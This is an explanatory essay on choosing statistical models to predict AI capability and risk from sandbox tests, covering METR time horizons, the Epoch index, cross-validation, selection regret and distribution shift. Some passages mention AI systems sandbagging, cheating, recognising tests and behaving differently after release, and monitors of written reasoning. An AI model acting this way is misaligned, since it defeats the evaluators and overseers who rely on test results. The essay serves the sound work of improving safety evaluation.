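# Choosing among competing models of AI capability and risk when the target shifts

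## The decision, the candidate models and the target

AI safety evaluation assesses what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, and how likely it is to cause serious harm. The companies that build AI systems do much of this work. Outside groups do some too, including METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced systems. The results inform the decision whether to release a new system as it is, add safeguards first, or delay its release.

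*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI makes this decision. A system starts in research, where staff train and test it in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with no live internet connection. It then goes to OpenAI's employees for practical work, and after that to the public. Each step requires a safety review, and OpenAI has held back one system, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reviewers in any such procedure have to judge from a system's behavior inside the sandbox what it would do outside. If the danger is a large cyberattack, or a system that its developers can no longer control, nobody can test for it by letting it happen. The reviewers therefore use a model to infer from the tests they can run what would happen in the cases they cannot test.

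### Two senses of "model"

The word "model" causes confusion because AI researchers use it for the trained AI itself, such as GPT-5. In statistics and the sciences, a model is a simplified description, often an equation or a curve, that people use to predict or explain something. From here on, "AI system" means the trained AI under evaluation, and "candidate model" means a statistical or explanatory model that predicts the system's capability, behaviour or risk. We call these models "candidates" because they compete, and several usually fit the same test results but give different predictions for the case that matters.

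A recent example shows how far careful people can disagree. METR spent about 11 weeks in 2026 using internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude systems, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic had concluded in August that its systems had not reached an early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those systems was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

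### Four kinds of candidate model

The simplest kind of model is a curve from the difficulty of a task to the chance that an AI system completes it. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes skilled people. For most tasks, it pays professionals to attempt the work and times their successful attempts. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

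The time horizon measures task length by how long the task takes a person. People often misread it as how long a system can work alone, but AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found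 that human time strongly predicts whether a system succeeds, but said the connection with real-world impact was unclear.

Plotting the horizons of successive AI systems over time gives a different candidate model, a capability curve that forecasters extend to predict what next year's systems will do. Cotra (2026) recounts one such forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her median guess to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, and by early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative. The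 estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to tell strong systems apart.

Forecasters draw the same sort of curve with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single capability score for each AI system. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and it stops being informative once the best systems score close to 100%. The *Overview* of the index explains how Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates which of two benchmarks is harder from the scores of systems that have taken both, and links these comparisons to relate all the benchmarks to each other. A system gets a higher ECI by doing better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so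 GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable.

The effect of a ten-point gain in ECI depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A system that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The calculation uses only benchmark scores.

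Evaluators also need a candidate model that maps test results to consequences in the world, because time horizons and ECI scores don't measure harm. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. The worry is that each new system would then arrive sooner and leave less time to check that it is safe. METR had Anthropic's test scores for every system the company had built, and around October 2025 their trend became about twice as steep. The scores alone couldn't show whether AI had caused the change, so METR also had to rule out extra computing power as the explanation and estimate AI's own share of the speed-up, which it put at about 80%.

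According to a note published by METR and written by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, a fuller map would require measuring how long a person spends prompting, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand, for tasks of a given length and an AI system with a given horizon. Doubling the horizon would not double the degree of automation. Even if a system needed half as many human interventions, its remaining failures would probably be more complicated, and each would take more labour to fix.

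The last kind of model explains why a system behaves well in tests, and it has no curve. Suppose an AI system refuses every dangerous request in an evaluation. Training may have given it a stable disposition to refuse, it may recognise dangerous requests only when they come in a familiar form, or it may detect that it is being tested. All three explanations predict the same test results but different behaviour after release. METR faced a version of this problem when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, because low scores on dangerous tasks would mean little if the system was underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped show that this was unlikely and also caught many cases of the system cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR further confidence that the results were not misleading.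 Evidence from written reasoning is only as reliable as the match between what a system writes and what it does, and OpenAI now measures how far monitors can rely on that match.

### Target and evidence conditions

The target is the quantity the safety decision depends on, together with the conditions under which it holds. For example, it could be the chance that a given AI system, running on customers' computers with customers' tools, carries out a damaging cyberattack within a year of release. The evidence conditions are the tasks, AI systems, dates and settings the available data come from. Any difference between the evidence conditions and the target conditions is a distribution shift.

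The tasks may be longer or harder than those in the tests. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next results, which included tasks that would take people far longer and others that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A success curve based on automatically graded software tasks would have given little warning of either result.

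The target may involve newer AI systems. Outsiders see only the systems that companies release, and companies hold stronger ones internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public systems can still claim a single jump in capability with otherwise unchanged progress, but that this reading no longer works once the internal systems are added to the chart.

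Tools and prompting may improve after the test. METR runs each AI system inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and manages the system's steps. It adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before the main run. Each run also has limits on time and on how much text the system can process. A time horizon therefore describes a system in a particular setup, and a user with a better scaffold or higher limits may get better results from the same system.

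Test prompts also do not represent how real users and adversaries behave. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how systems behave in practice. A system can respond properly at first but give harmful information after a user has gradually changed the context or rephrased the request many times.

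Finally, the quantity measured in the test may differ from the one that matters for the decision, as when evaluators measure a benchmark score but care about harm or research output. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI for actual research. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His conclusion that the charts are badly misleading seems too strong as a verdict on the measurements, since METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that the systems it tests score substantially lower when judged holistically than when graded automatically. But it is a fair criticism of people who read a horizon on test tasks as a horizon on jobs. It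 also does not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerned "well specified tasks", as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes.

These shifts can bias test results in either direction. Stronger internal systems, better scaffolds and persistent adversaries make tests understate the danger. Tidy tasks with automatic grading tend to make tests overstate what a system can do in a messy workplace. An evaluator who adds a safety margin to the test result has to know which effect is larger, and can't learn that from the result itself.

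### Three standards for a candidate model

A candidate model can be judged by three standards, and it can meet one and fail the next. The first is fitting past data, which is easy because a sufficiently flexible curve will pass close to almost any set of points. The second is predicting new data of the same kind, which evaluators check with held-out error, the average error on data that come from the evidence conditions but were not used to fit the model. The third is being adequate for the decision, which the first two do not guarantee.

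The philosopher of science Wendy Parker worked out this last standard in *Model Evaluation* (2020), with weather and climate models as her main examples. On her adequacy-for-purpose view, people should ask whether someone can do a particular job with a model, rather than whether it is good in general or even how accurately it represents the world. She calls a model adequate in a single instance if using it there achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy depends on the combination of the thing the model represents (Parker's narrower meaning of "target"), the user, the method, the background circumstances and the goal.

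She illustrates these conditions with a storm-surge model, which is used to predict whether the sea will rise above a hazardous level at certain places on the US coast within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who follow a set procedure, with working computers and in a climate like today's. If any of these conditions changes, the model may no longer be adequate, even though its equations are the same. A model can also predict well without being accurate in every part, because large errors in its components can cancel out. This is one reason why good performance in one setting may not carry over to another.

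People can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly, by using it for its real purpose many times and counting the successes. Parker's counterexample is a computer model of how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a local nuclear reactor, which scientists cannot test this way before a breach happens. They can check how well the model simulates the spread of other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, success there gives only weak support. The safety reviewer with sandbox results is in much the same position. Besides the test results, the reviewer needs a reason to think that the differences between the sandbox and the world do not matter for this candidate model, and Parker admits that such reasons are often hard to find.

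Measurements of the time horizon are adequate for some purposes and inadequate for others. According to METR's note on their limits, the project mainly set out to estimate the long-run rate of growth. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether GPT-2, a system from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. The same data cannot show whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Nor can they support an estimate of the horizon at 99% reliability, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. Climate scientists apply the same principle. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other variables.

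One objection is that the standard is too demanding to be useful, since evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model meets it. Parker replies that this is an unfortunate limit on what people know, not a fault in the view, and suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still worth achieving. A model that cannot predict what will happen may be able to show what could happen. METR made this kind of claim about Anthropic's threshold when it called a crossing plausible without claiming to have established one. A finding of plausibility may be enough to act on when a threshold is meant to give early warning.

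Wallis (2026) raises a different difficulty in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. Using an example from microbiome research, she argues that adequacy for purpose can fail as a tool of evaluation when one group produces the data and another uses them. Her argument concerns models of data, but AI evaluation has the same division of labour. Benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that current systems cannot do but that systems a year or two later might, which is sensible for tracking progress. A reviewer deciding on a release then uses those ready-made tasks for a different purpose.

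## How held-out error picks a model

Evaluators usually choose the candidate model with the lowest held-out error. Suppose an AI system has attempted 400 tasks, and an evaluator has eight candidate curves relating task length to the chance of success. The evaluator holds out 200 randomly chosen tasks, fits all eight curves to the other 200, and uses each fitted curve to predict the results on the held-out tasks. A loss function scores each prediction, with higher scores for worse predictions. If the loss is squared error, a curve that gave the system a 70% chance of success scores 0.09 if the system succeeded and 0.49 if it failed. The evaluator averages the 200 losses for each curve and picks the curve with the lowest average.

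The second set of tasks guards against overfitting, in which a flexible model fits random noise in the data as well as real patterns. Ding, Tarokh and Yang demonstrate this in *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) with artificial time series in which each value depends on the previous three, plus random noise. They fitted models that used from 1 to 15 earlier values. Error on the fitting data fell with every value they added, but error on new data was lowest for the model that used three.

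They then generated series in which each value depended on the ten before it. The ten-value model correctly described this process and predicted new data best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but not with 100 or 500, which were too few to estimate its parameters well. Which candidate is best therefore depends on the amount of data, the set of candidates and the loss. A forecaster with data on only a few AI systems may do better with a simple trend than with a more realistic model.

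### Cross-validation and its approximations

Setting aside half the tasks wastes data when there are few of them. In k-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the data into k parts, often ten, fits each candidate to all but one part, predicts the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. The candidate's score is its average loss over the parts. Leave-one-out validation is the extreme case, with a single data point in each part. For a trend through 15 AI systems, the evaluator fits each candidate 15 times, each time to 14 systems.

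The held-out score comes from a candidate fitted to slightly less data than the evaluator has, so it usually overestimates the error slightly. Leave-one-out validation keeps this bias small, but it isn't necessarily the best way to choose a model. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) cites experiments by Breiman and Spector in which leave-one-out gave the best estimates of each candidate's error, but ten-fold validation was better at picking the best candidate. To pick well, an evaluator only has to rank the leading candidates correctly, and a method can do that even if all its estimates are somewhat off.

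Many candidate models give probabilities, and statisticians often score these by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a curve gave an outcome a 90% chance and it occurred, the score is −0.11. It is −0.69 for a 50% chance and −4.61 for a 1% chance, so a model loses a great deal by being confident and wrong. The expected log predictive density, or ELPD, is the total score a model should expect on a new data set of the same size. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it as

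ELPD = Σᵢ ∫ q(ỹᵢ) · log p(ỹᵢ | y) dỹᵢ

where y is the data already observed, p(ỹᵢ | y) is the probability density the fitted model gives to a possible new value, and q is the true distribution of new values. (For successes and failures, the integral is just a sum over the two outcomes.) A higher ELPD is better.

Nobody knows q, so the evaluator has to estimate the ELPD. Scoring the model on the data used to fit it overestimates the ELPD. The leave-one-out estimate is Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ), where y₋ᵢ means all the data except point i. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) advises extra care when two candidates' estimates differ by less than about 4, because the usual standard error can be too small when models are very similar.

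Before computers made repeated fitting cheap, statisticians looked for formulas that would give a similar answer from a single fit. The two best known are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a linear model with p parameters, n data points and a residual sum of squares RSS, which is the total squared error on the fitting data, the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives them as

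AIC = n · log(RSS/n) + 2p

BIC = n · log(RSS/n) + p · log n

AIC and BIC each have one term that rewards a close fit and another that penalizes complexity, and the model with the lowest total is chosen. AIC approximates predictive error, and with enough data it agrees with leave-one-out validation. BIC approximates the Bayes factor, which compares how probable two models made the observed data, averaged over the parameter values each model allows.

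The penalties differ in how much an extra parameter, such as a change of slope at a known date, must improve a trend's fit to be worth adding. With 15 points, it must cut the squared error by at least 12.5% under AIC and 16.5% under BIC. With 200 points, the thresholds are about 1% and 2.6%. Both formulas rely on approximations for large samples, so neither threshold is very reliable at 15 points.

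Statisticians disagree about which criterion to prefer. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) favours BIC because it is consistent, meaning that if the true model is among the candidates, the chance of selecting it approaches 1 as the data grow. *Linear Model and Extensions* recommends AIC because people can rarely justify assuming that a linear model is correct. According to Arlot and Celisse, Yang proved in 2005 that no procedure for regression can fully combine the strengths of AIC and BIC. In AI evaluation the argument for AIC seems stronger, since nobody thinks that a two-parameter curve is the true law connecting task length with success. But AIC, like the ELPD, estimates error on new data of the same kind. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) explicitly defines the ELPD for data from the same generating mechanism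 and does not consider data shifts.

### What the lowest error guarantees

Under favourable conditions, it is possible to limit how bad the choice can be. Call the target error of the chosen candidate minus that of the best available one the selection regret. Suppose there are K fixed candidates, n independent held-out points from the target distribution, and a loss that always lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selection regret is at most

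2 · √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. It implies that the chance that one candidate's measured error differs from its true error by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With K candidates, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most K times as large. Setting that total equal to δ gives t = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)). If every measured error is within t of the true error, the winner's true error is at most t above its measured error. The winner's measured error is no higher than the best candidate's, which is at most t above the best candidate's true error. The winner's true error is therefore at most 2t above the best candidate's.

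For eight candidates and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.24 when n is 200. A capability trend through frontier AI systems may have only about 15 points, which gives a limit of 0.88 and rules out almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Even that limit assumes that all 15 systems are held out and the candidates are fitted to something else. A limit of 0.05 would require about 4,600 held-out points. Adding candidates has much less effect. With 800 instead of eight, the limit at 200 points rises only from 0.24 to 0.32.

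The formula covers the worst case, and actual regret is often much smaller. All the candidates are tested on the same held-out tasks, so an unusually hard batch raises all their errors together and may leave their order unchanged. The evaluator can also use the limit to filter out bad candidates. With 200 points, a candidate whose true error is more than 0.24 above the best has at most a 5% chance of being selected. Held-out error will nearly always rule out a curve that overfits its fitting data, or one that predicts success on tasks where the system almost always fails. Choosing among the three or four sensible candidates that remain is harder, because their errors are close.

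Each condition in the guarantee can fail in AI evaluation. The candidates must be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out results. If an evaluator draws a ninth curve after seeing where the first eight went wrong, the held-out data have become fitting data for the ninth. The held-out points must be independent of one another and of the points used for fitting, which is doubtful when many tasks come from the same source. The loss must have an upper limit, so that one very bad prediction cannot dominate the average. Squared error on a probability has such a limit, but the log score does not, because it grows without bound as the probability a model gave to what happened approaches zero.

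The points must also come from the target distribution. If they come from the evidence conditions, the formula limits the regret only under those conditions, not on the target. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a known difference between the two by giving some points more weight, a method called importance weighting. Finally, the guarantee is relative to the candidates, so if all eight curves are wrong about tasks that take a week, the selected curve will be wrong about them too.

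Noise, dependence between data points or a badly chosen loss can make the evaluator pick the wrong candidate or misjudge how good it is, even when the evidence conditions match the target exactly.

### Noise

Suppose all eight candidates have a true average loss of 0.30, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 15 held-out points, the standard error of each measured average is about 0.10. The evaluator will pick the candidate with the lowest measured average. If the measurement errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of eight is on average 1.4 standard errors below the true value, so the winner will appear to have a loss of about 0.15, half its true loss. With 200 points, it will appear to have a loss of about 0.26.

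Selection regret in this example is zero because the candidates are equally good, but the winner's measured error is too low on average. An evaluator who uses it to set a safety margin will tend to make the margin too small, even though each of the eight measurements was unbiased before the selection. The effect is weaker when the candidates' errors are correlated, as they usually are on shared data. McLatchie and Vehtari call this bias selection-induced bias. They find that it is negligible with a few candidates, or when one is clearly better than the rest, and that it tends to grow with the number of candidates and with repeated rounds of selection.

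When the candidates are not equally good, noise can also lead to choosing a worse one. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two versions of a standard classification method on 13 data sets. The simple version used one setting to control how closely two cases had to resemble each other across all their inputs. The flexible version had a separate setting for each input, and making them all equal reproduced the simple version. They chose the settings by leave-one-out validation. The flexible version got the better validation score on most of the data sets, but it was significantly more accurate on new data on only one of the 13.

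On the heart-disease data, the version with 13 inputs to adjust had a lower validation loss than the simple version (37.0 against 42.6) but a higher error rate on new cases (22.8% against 16.7%). With that many inputs and 170 cases, the search had found settings that suited those particular cases. This is overfitting during model selection, and holding data out does not prevent it when the search uses the same held-out data many times. The comparison with AI evaluations is loose, since a search over continuous settings in effect chooses among a very large number of candidates, and eight curves chosen in advance leave far less room for overfitting. However, an evaluator who tries different transformations, cut-off dates and exclusions for each curve has more than eight candidates and may not have counted them.

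Cawley and Talbot also measured how misleading the selected model's score can be. Some researchers choose the settings using all the data and then cross-validate the chosen model as if they had fixed the settings in advance. On all 13 data sets, this made the error look lower than it was, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. On the thyroid data, it gave an error rate of 3.7%, while a sound procedure gave 4.3%. In many cases the bias was about as large as the typical difference between good competing methods.

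The remedy is to treat selection as part of the fitting. In each round of cross-validation, the evaluator leaves out one part of the data, repeats the whole selection on the rest, and scores the winner on the part left out. This procedure, called nested cross-validation, estimates the error of the entire process, including its mistakes in choosing. It needs many more fits, which is a problem for models that are slow to fit but hardly for a curve with two parameters. A simpler alternative is to reserve a third set of data and use it once, to score the chosen model. McLatchie and Vehtari offer a correction that needs less computation and estimates the likely bias from the spread of the ordinary cross-validation scores.

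None of these corrections adds information about which candidate is best. The evaluator needs more held-out data or a less variable way of scoring for that. When Cawley and Talbot increased the validation set from 64 cases to 256, the selected settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones. They conclude that low variance in a selection criterion is at least as important as freedom from bias. More held-out data is hard to get for capability trends, because the number of frontier systems grows by only a few each year.

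### Dependence between data points

Test suites often contain families of related tasks, such as ten bugs in the same program or ten versions of one security exercise. A random split will put some members of each family in the fitting data and others in the held-out data, so the held-out tasks will resemble tasks used for fitting. A candidate model might add an adjustment for each family to its curve. If the system does well on five bugs in a program, this candidate will accurately predict its performance on the other five and beat a plain curve based on task length. The adjustments don't help on a program outside the suite, where this candidate may be worse than the plain curve.

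This is leakage, which occurs when information about the held-out data reaches the model through the data used for fitting. Medical statisticians encounter it when patients are grouped by hospital. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) explains that leaving out single observations overestimates how well a model will perform on a new group, because each observation resembles others from its own group. The usual solution is to leave out whole groups at a time, as METR did with task families when it compared success curves. Whether this is right depends on the target. If the decision concerns more bugs in the same programs, the family adjustments are useful and a random split tests them fairly.

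Dependence between tasks also reduces the evidence. Suppose the 200 held-out tasks come from 20 families, and tasks in the same family always give the same loss. The evaluator then has 20 independent observations, and the limit on selection regret for eight candidates rises from 0.24 to 0.76. Real families are less uniform, so the true limit lies between these figures, but an evaluator who only counts tasks will overestimate the evidence.

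Data collected over time have a similar problem. Successive AI systems from one company share data, code and training methods, and a system's score is likely to resemble those of the systems just before and after. Leave-one-out validation lets a flexible curve use both neighbours to fill in the missing point, which is much easier than predicting the next system. Arlot and Celisse report Hart and Wehrly's finding that, with positively correlated data, cross-validation selects smoothed curves that follow the data too closely. When the dependence fades quickly, statisticians can leave a gap between the fitting data and the held-out point.

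A gap is not enough if the process changes over time, as AI progress may. In that case, the only approach Arlot and Celisse consider generally reasonable is to fit on the earlier data and predict the later data in order. Expanding-window validation does this repeatedly. It removes the advantage of fitting on future data, but it leaves fewer points to score, which makes the error estimate noisier.

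### The choice of loss

Two evaluators who test the same candidate models on the same held-out data can rank them in opposite orders if they measure error differently. For example, two candidate models might predict the time horizons of two AI systems, whose true values are 10 minutes and 600 minutes.

| | Prediction for the 10-minute system | Prediction for the 600-minute system | Mean squared error in minutes | Mean squared error in base-2 logarithms |
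|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 600 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 10 | 660 | 1,800 | 0.009 |

A is far better if error is measured in minutes, because B's error of 60 minutes is six times A's error of 10, and squaring widens the gap. B is far better if error is measured in logarithms, which compare proportional errors. A's prediction for the weaker system is off by a factor of two, while B's prediction for the stronger system is off by only 10%. The example has no noise or leakage, and more data of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

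The right way to measure error depends on the decision. A forecaster estimating how fast horizons are growing should use logarithms, because growth is a matter of ratios. The true increase from 10 to 600 minutes is 5.9 doublings, compared with 6.0 under B and 4.9 under A. A reviewer who must apply extra safeguards once a system's horizon passes 630 minutes would be better served by A, because B would wrongly place the stronger system above the threshold. If the threshold were 15 minutes, A would wrongly place the weaker system above it.

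When models predict probabilities, the choice of loss function matters most for rare events. Suppose an AI system completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 100. One candidate model correctly gives a probability of 1%, and another gives 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 100. Under squared error, the second candidate's expected loss is only about 1% higher than the first's, so an evaluator would need a very large number of attempts to tell them apart. Under the log score, it is about 65% higher. The log score is therefore more useful for a rare and serious harm, even though, unlike squared error, it does not satisfy the guarantee above.

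A model that has learned almost nothing can still have a low loss. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested ways of choosing among neural networks that predict how well variants of a protein work. On data for the enzyme amylase, where the test variants differed from those used for fitting, one selection rule beat ordinary validation on squared error in all 20 repetitions. The network it typically chose gave nearly the same prediction for every variant. Predicting the average was close to the best any network could do on squared error, but it doesn't help a biologist decide which variant to make. Measuring how well the networks ranked the variants would have exposed the problem.

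The same could happen with a candidate model of AI risk that predicts the same low average rate of harm for every system. Its squared error may be very low if harm is rare, but a reviewer couldn't use it to decide which system to hold back. Evaluators should therefore derive the loss from the decision and fix it before they see any results. If they try several losses and report the one that makes their preferred candidate look best, they add another round of selection that the reported error does not account for.

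## How a shift changes which model is best

The previous section's limit on selection regret holds only if the held-out points come from the target distribution, and reviewers of AI systems rarely have such points. Held-out error can still be used to pick the right candidate without them, under conditions that follow from a little algebra.

### When the order survives

Let H be a candidate's average error under the evidence conditions and T its average error on the target. The difference, S = T − H, is the candidate's shift term. For two candidates A and B,

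T_A = H_A + S_A

T_B = H_B + S_B

Suppose A has the lower held-out error. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

T_B − T_A = (H_B − H_A) − (S_A − S_B)

The first bracket is A's lead under the evidence conditions. The second is how much more the shift hurts A than B. A is therefore still the better candidate on the target exactly when

S_A − S_B < H_B − H_A

Only the difference between the shift terms can change which model is best, so a shift can greatly increase both models' errors without changing the choice. If A has an error of 0.10 and B an error of 0.12, and the shift adds 0.30 to both, the errors rise to 0.40 and 0.42 and A is still better. A also remains better if the shift multiplies both errors by the same factor. A shift can also reduce both errors and reverse the order, for example by lowering A's error to 0.09 and B's to 0.05. If predictions get worse after a system's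 release, an evaluator learns that the safety margin was too small, but not that another model would have done better.

When the order reverses, the selection regret equals the difference in shift terms minus A's lead. With more than two candidates, the winner remains the best choice if the condition holds between it and each of its rivals. Preserving the full ranking requires the condition to hold for every pair, but the evaluator doesn't need this, because lower-ranked candidates can change places without affecting the choice.

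In practice the evaluator has only an estimate of H. More held-out data make that estimate more precise but give no information about S if they come from the evidence conditions. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, prove a version of this for losses between 0 and 1. If an evaluator picks the best of K candidates on m independent points, the expected selection regret is at most

√( ln K / (2m) ) + 2Δ

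where Δ is the largest shift term in absolute value. For eight candidates, the first part falls from about 0.07 with 200 points to 0.015 with 4,600. The second part stays the same however many points the evaluator collects.

This limit can be far too high. If a shift adds 0.30 to every candidate's error, 2Δ is 0.60, although the shift causes no regret. The same proof works if we replace 2Δ with the gap between the largest and smallest shift terms, which is zero in this case.

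### A changing mix of short and long tasks

Suppose two candidate models predict whether an AI system will complete a task. Model A has an average squared error of 0.02 on short tasks and 0.30 on long ones, while Model B has 0.05 and 0.10. Model A is very accurate on short tasks, but on long tasks it does worse than a model that gives every task a 50% chance, which would score 0.25.

If p is the share of long tasks, A's average error is 0.02 + 0.28p and B's is 0.05 + 0.05p.

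| Share of long tasks | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.034 | 0.0525 |
| 13% | 0.0564 | 0.0565 |
| 70% | 0.216 | 0.085 |

Models A and B have equal errors when 0.23p = 0.03, where p is the share of long tasks, so the break-even point is about 13%. On a test suite with 5% long tasks, A's error is lower by 0.0185. If 70% of the target's tasks are long, the shift raises A's error by 0.182 and B's by 0.0325 (the shift terms). The difference between these increases, about 0.15, is larger than A's lead on the test suite, so B is better on the target. An evaluator who picks A has a selection regret of 0.131.

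Collecting more tasks in the original proportions does not help. With 200,000 held-out tasks instead of 200, the evaluator would know the averages of 0.034 and 0.0525 almost exactly and would be more confident in the wrong choice.

The evaluator could find the problem in the same data by looking at short and long tasks separately. They could then work out the 13% threshold and judge only whether the target lies above or below it, which is much easier than estimating the exact mix. But a suite of 200 tasks with 5% long ones contains only ten long tasks, so the error estimates for long tasks would be uncertain, and a suite with no long tasks would not reveal the problem at all.

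*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term subpopulation shift for cases where the evidence and the target are mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. The framework includes cases where a group is missing from the evidence but present in the target. The evaluator then has no error to put in the table for that group and has to extrapolate from the others.

If A had been better than B on both short and long tasks, it would have been better for every mix. A change in the mix can reverse the order only if each candidate is better on some kind of task. Evaluators can check for this before they know anything about the target by comparing the leading candidates at each task length and on each type of task in the suite.

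### Changes in inputs, base rates and the relation

In the example, the system's chance of success on a task of a given length stayed the same, and only the lengths changed. Other shifts work differently. Let x be the information that a candidate model uses, such as task length, and y the outcome it predicts.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs x changes, but the probability of each y given x does not. Importance weighting can correct for this shift if the evaluator knows how common each x will be in the target and has evidence covering all the relevant values of x.

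When base rates change, the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose two models use the first steps of an AI system's run to predict whether the run will end in a harmful action. Model C flags 90% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. Model D flags 60% and 0.1%. In a test where half the runs are harmful, C is wrong 7.5% of the time and D about 20%. After release, if one run in 1,000 is harmful, C is wrong 5% of the time and D only 0.14%. D has the lower error rate whenever fewer than about 14% of runs are harmful.

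The meaning of a flag changes too. When C flags a run in the test, there is a 95% chance that the run is harmful. After release the chance is below 2%, even though C flags the same proportion of harmful runs and the same proportion of harmless ones. (Counting errors this way treats a missed attack as no worse than a false alarm, which few reviewers would accept. A different loss would move the point at which the order reverses.)

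When the relation between x and y changes, the same x leads to a different y. For example, a new scaffold might raise an AI system's success rate at every task length, or a system might recognise that it is being tested and act differently after release. A structural break in a capability trend is a change of this kind over time. Reweighting old data cannot correct for such a change, because the old data describe a relation that no longer holds. The evaluator needs either some data from the target or an argument about how the relation has changed.

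Which kind of shift has occurred depends partly on what the candidate model includes. If x is only the length of a task, a better scaffold changes the relation between x and success. If x also records the scaffold, the relation may stay the same, and the new scaffold is a change in x. Recording the scaffold helps only if the evidence includes several scaffolds, since otherwise the evaluator cannot estimate the effect of a new one. Similarly, if real tasks are messier than test tasks of the same length and the candidate model ignores messiness, a change in the mix of tasks will look like a change in the relation between length and success.

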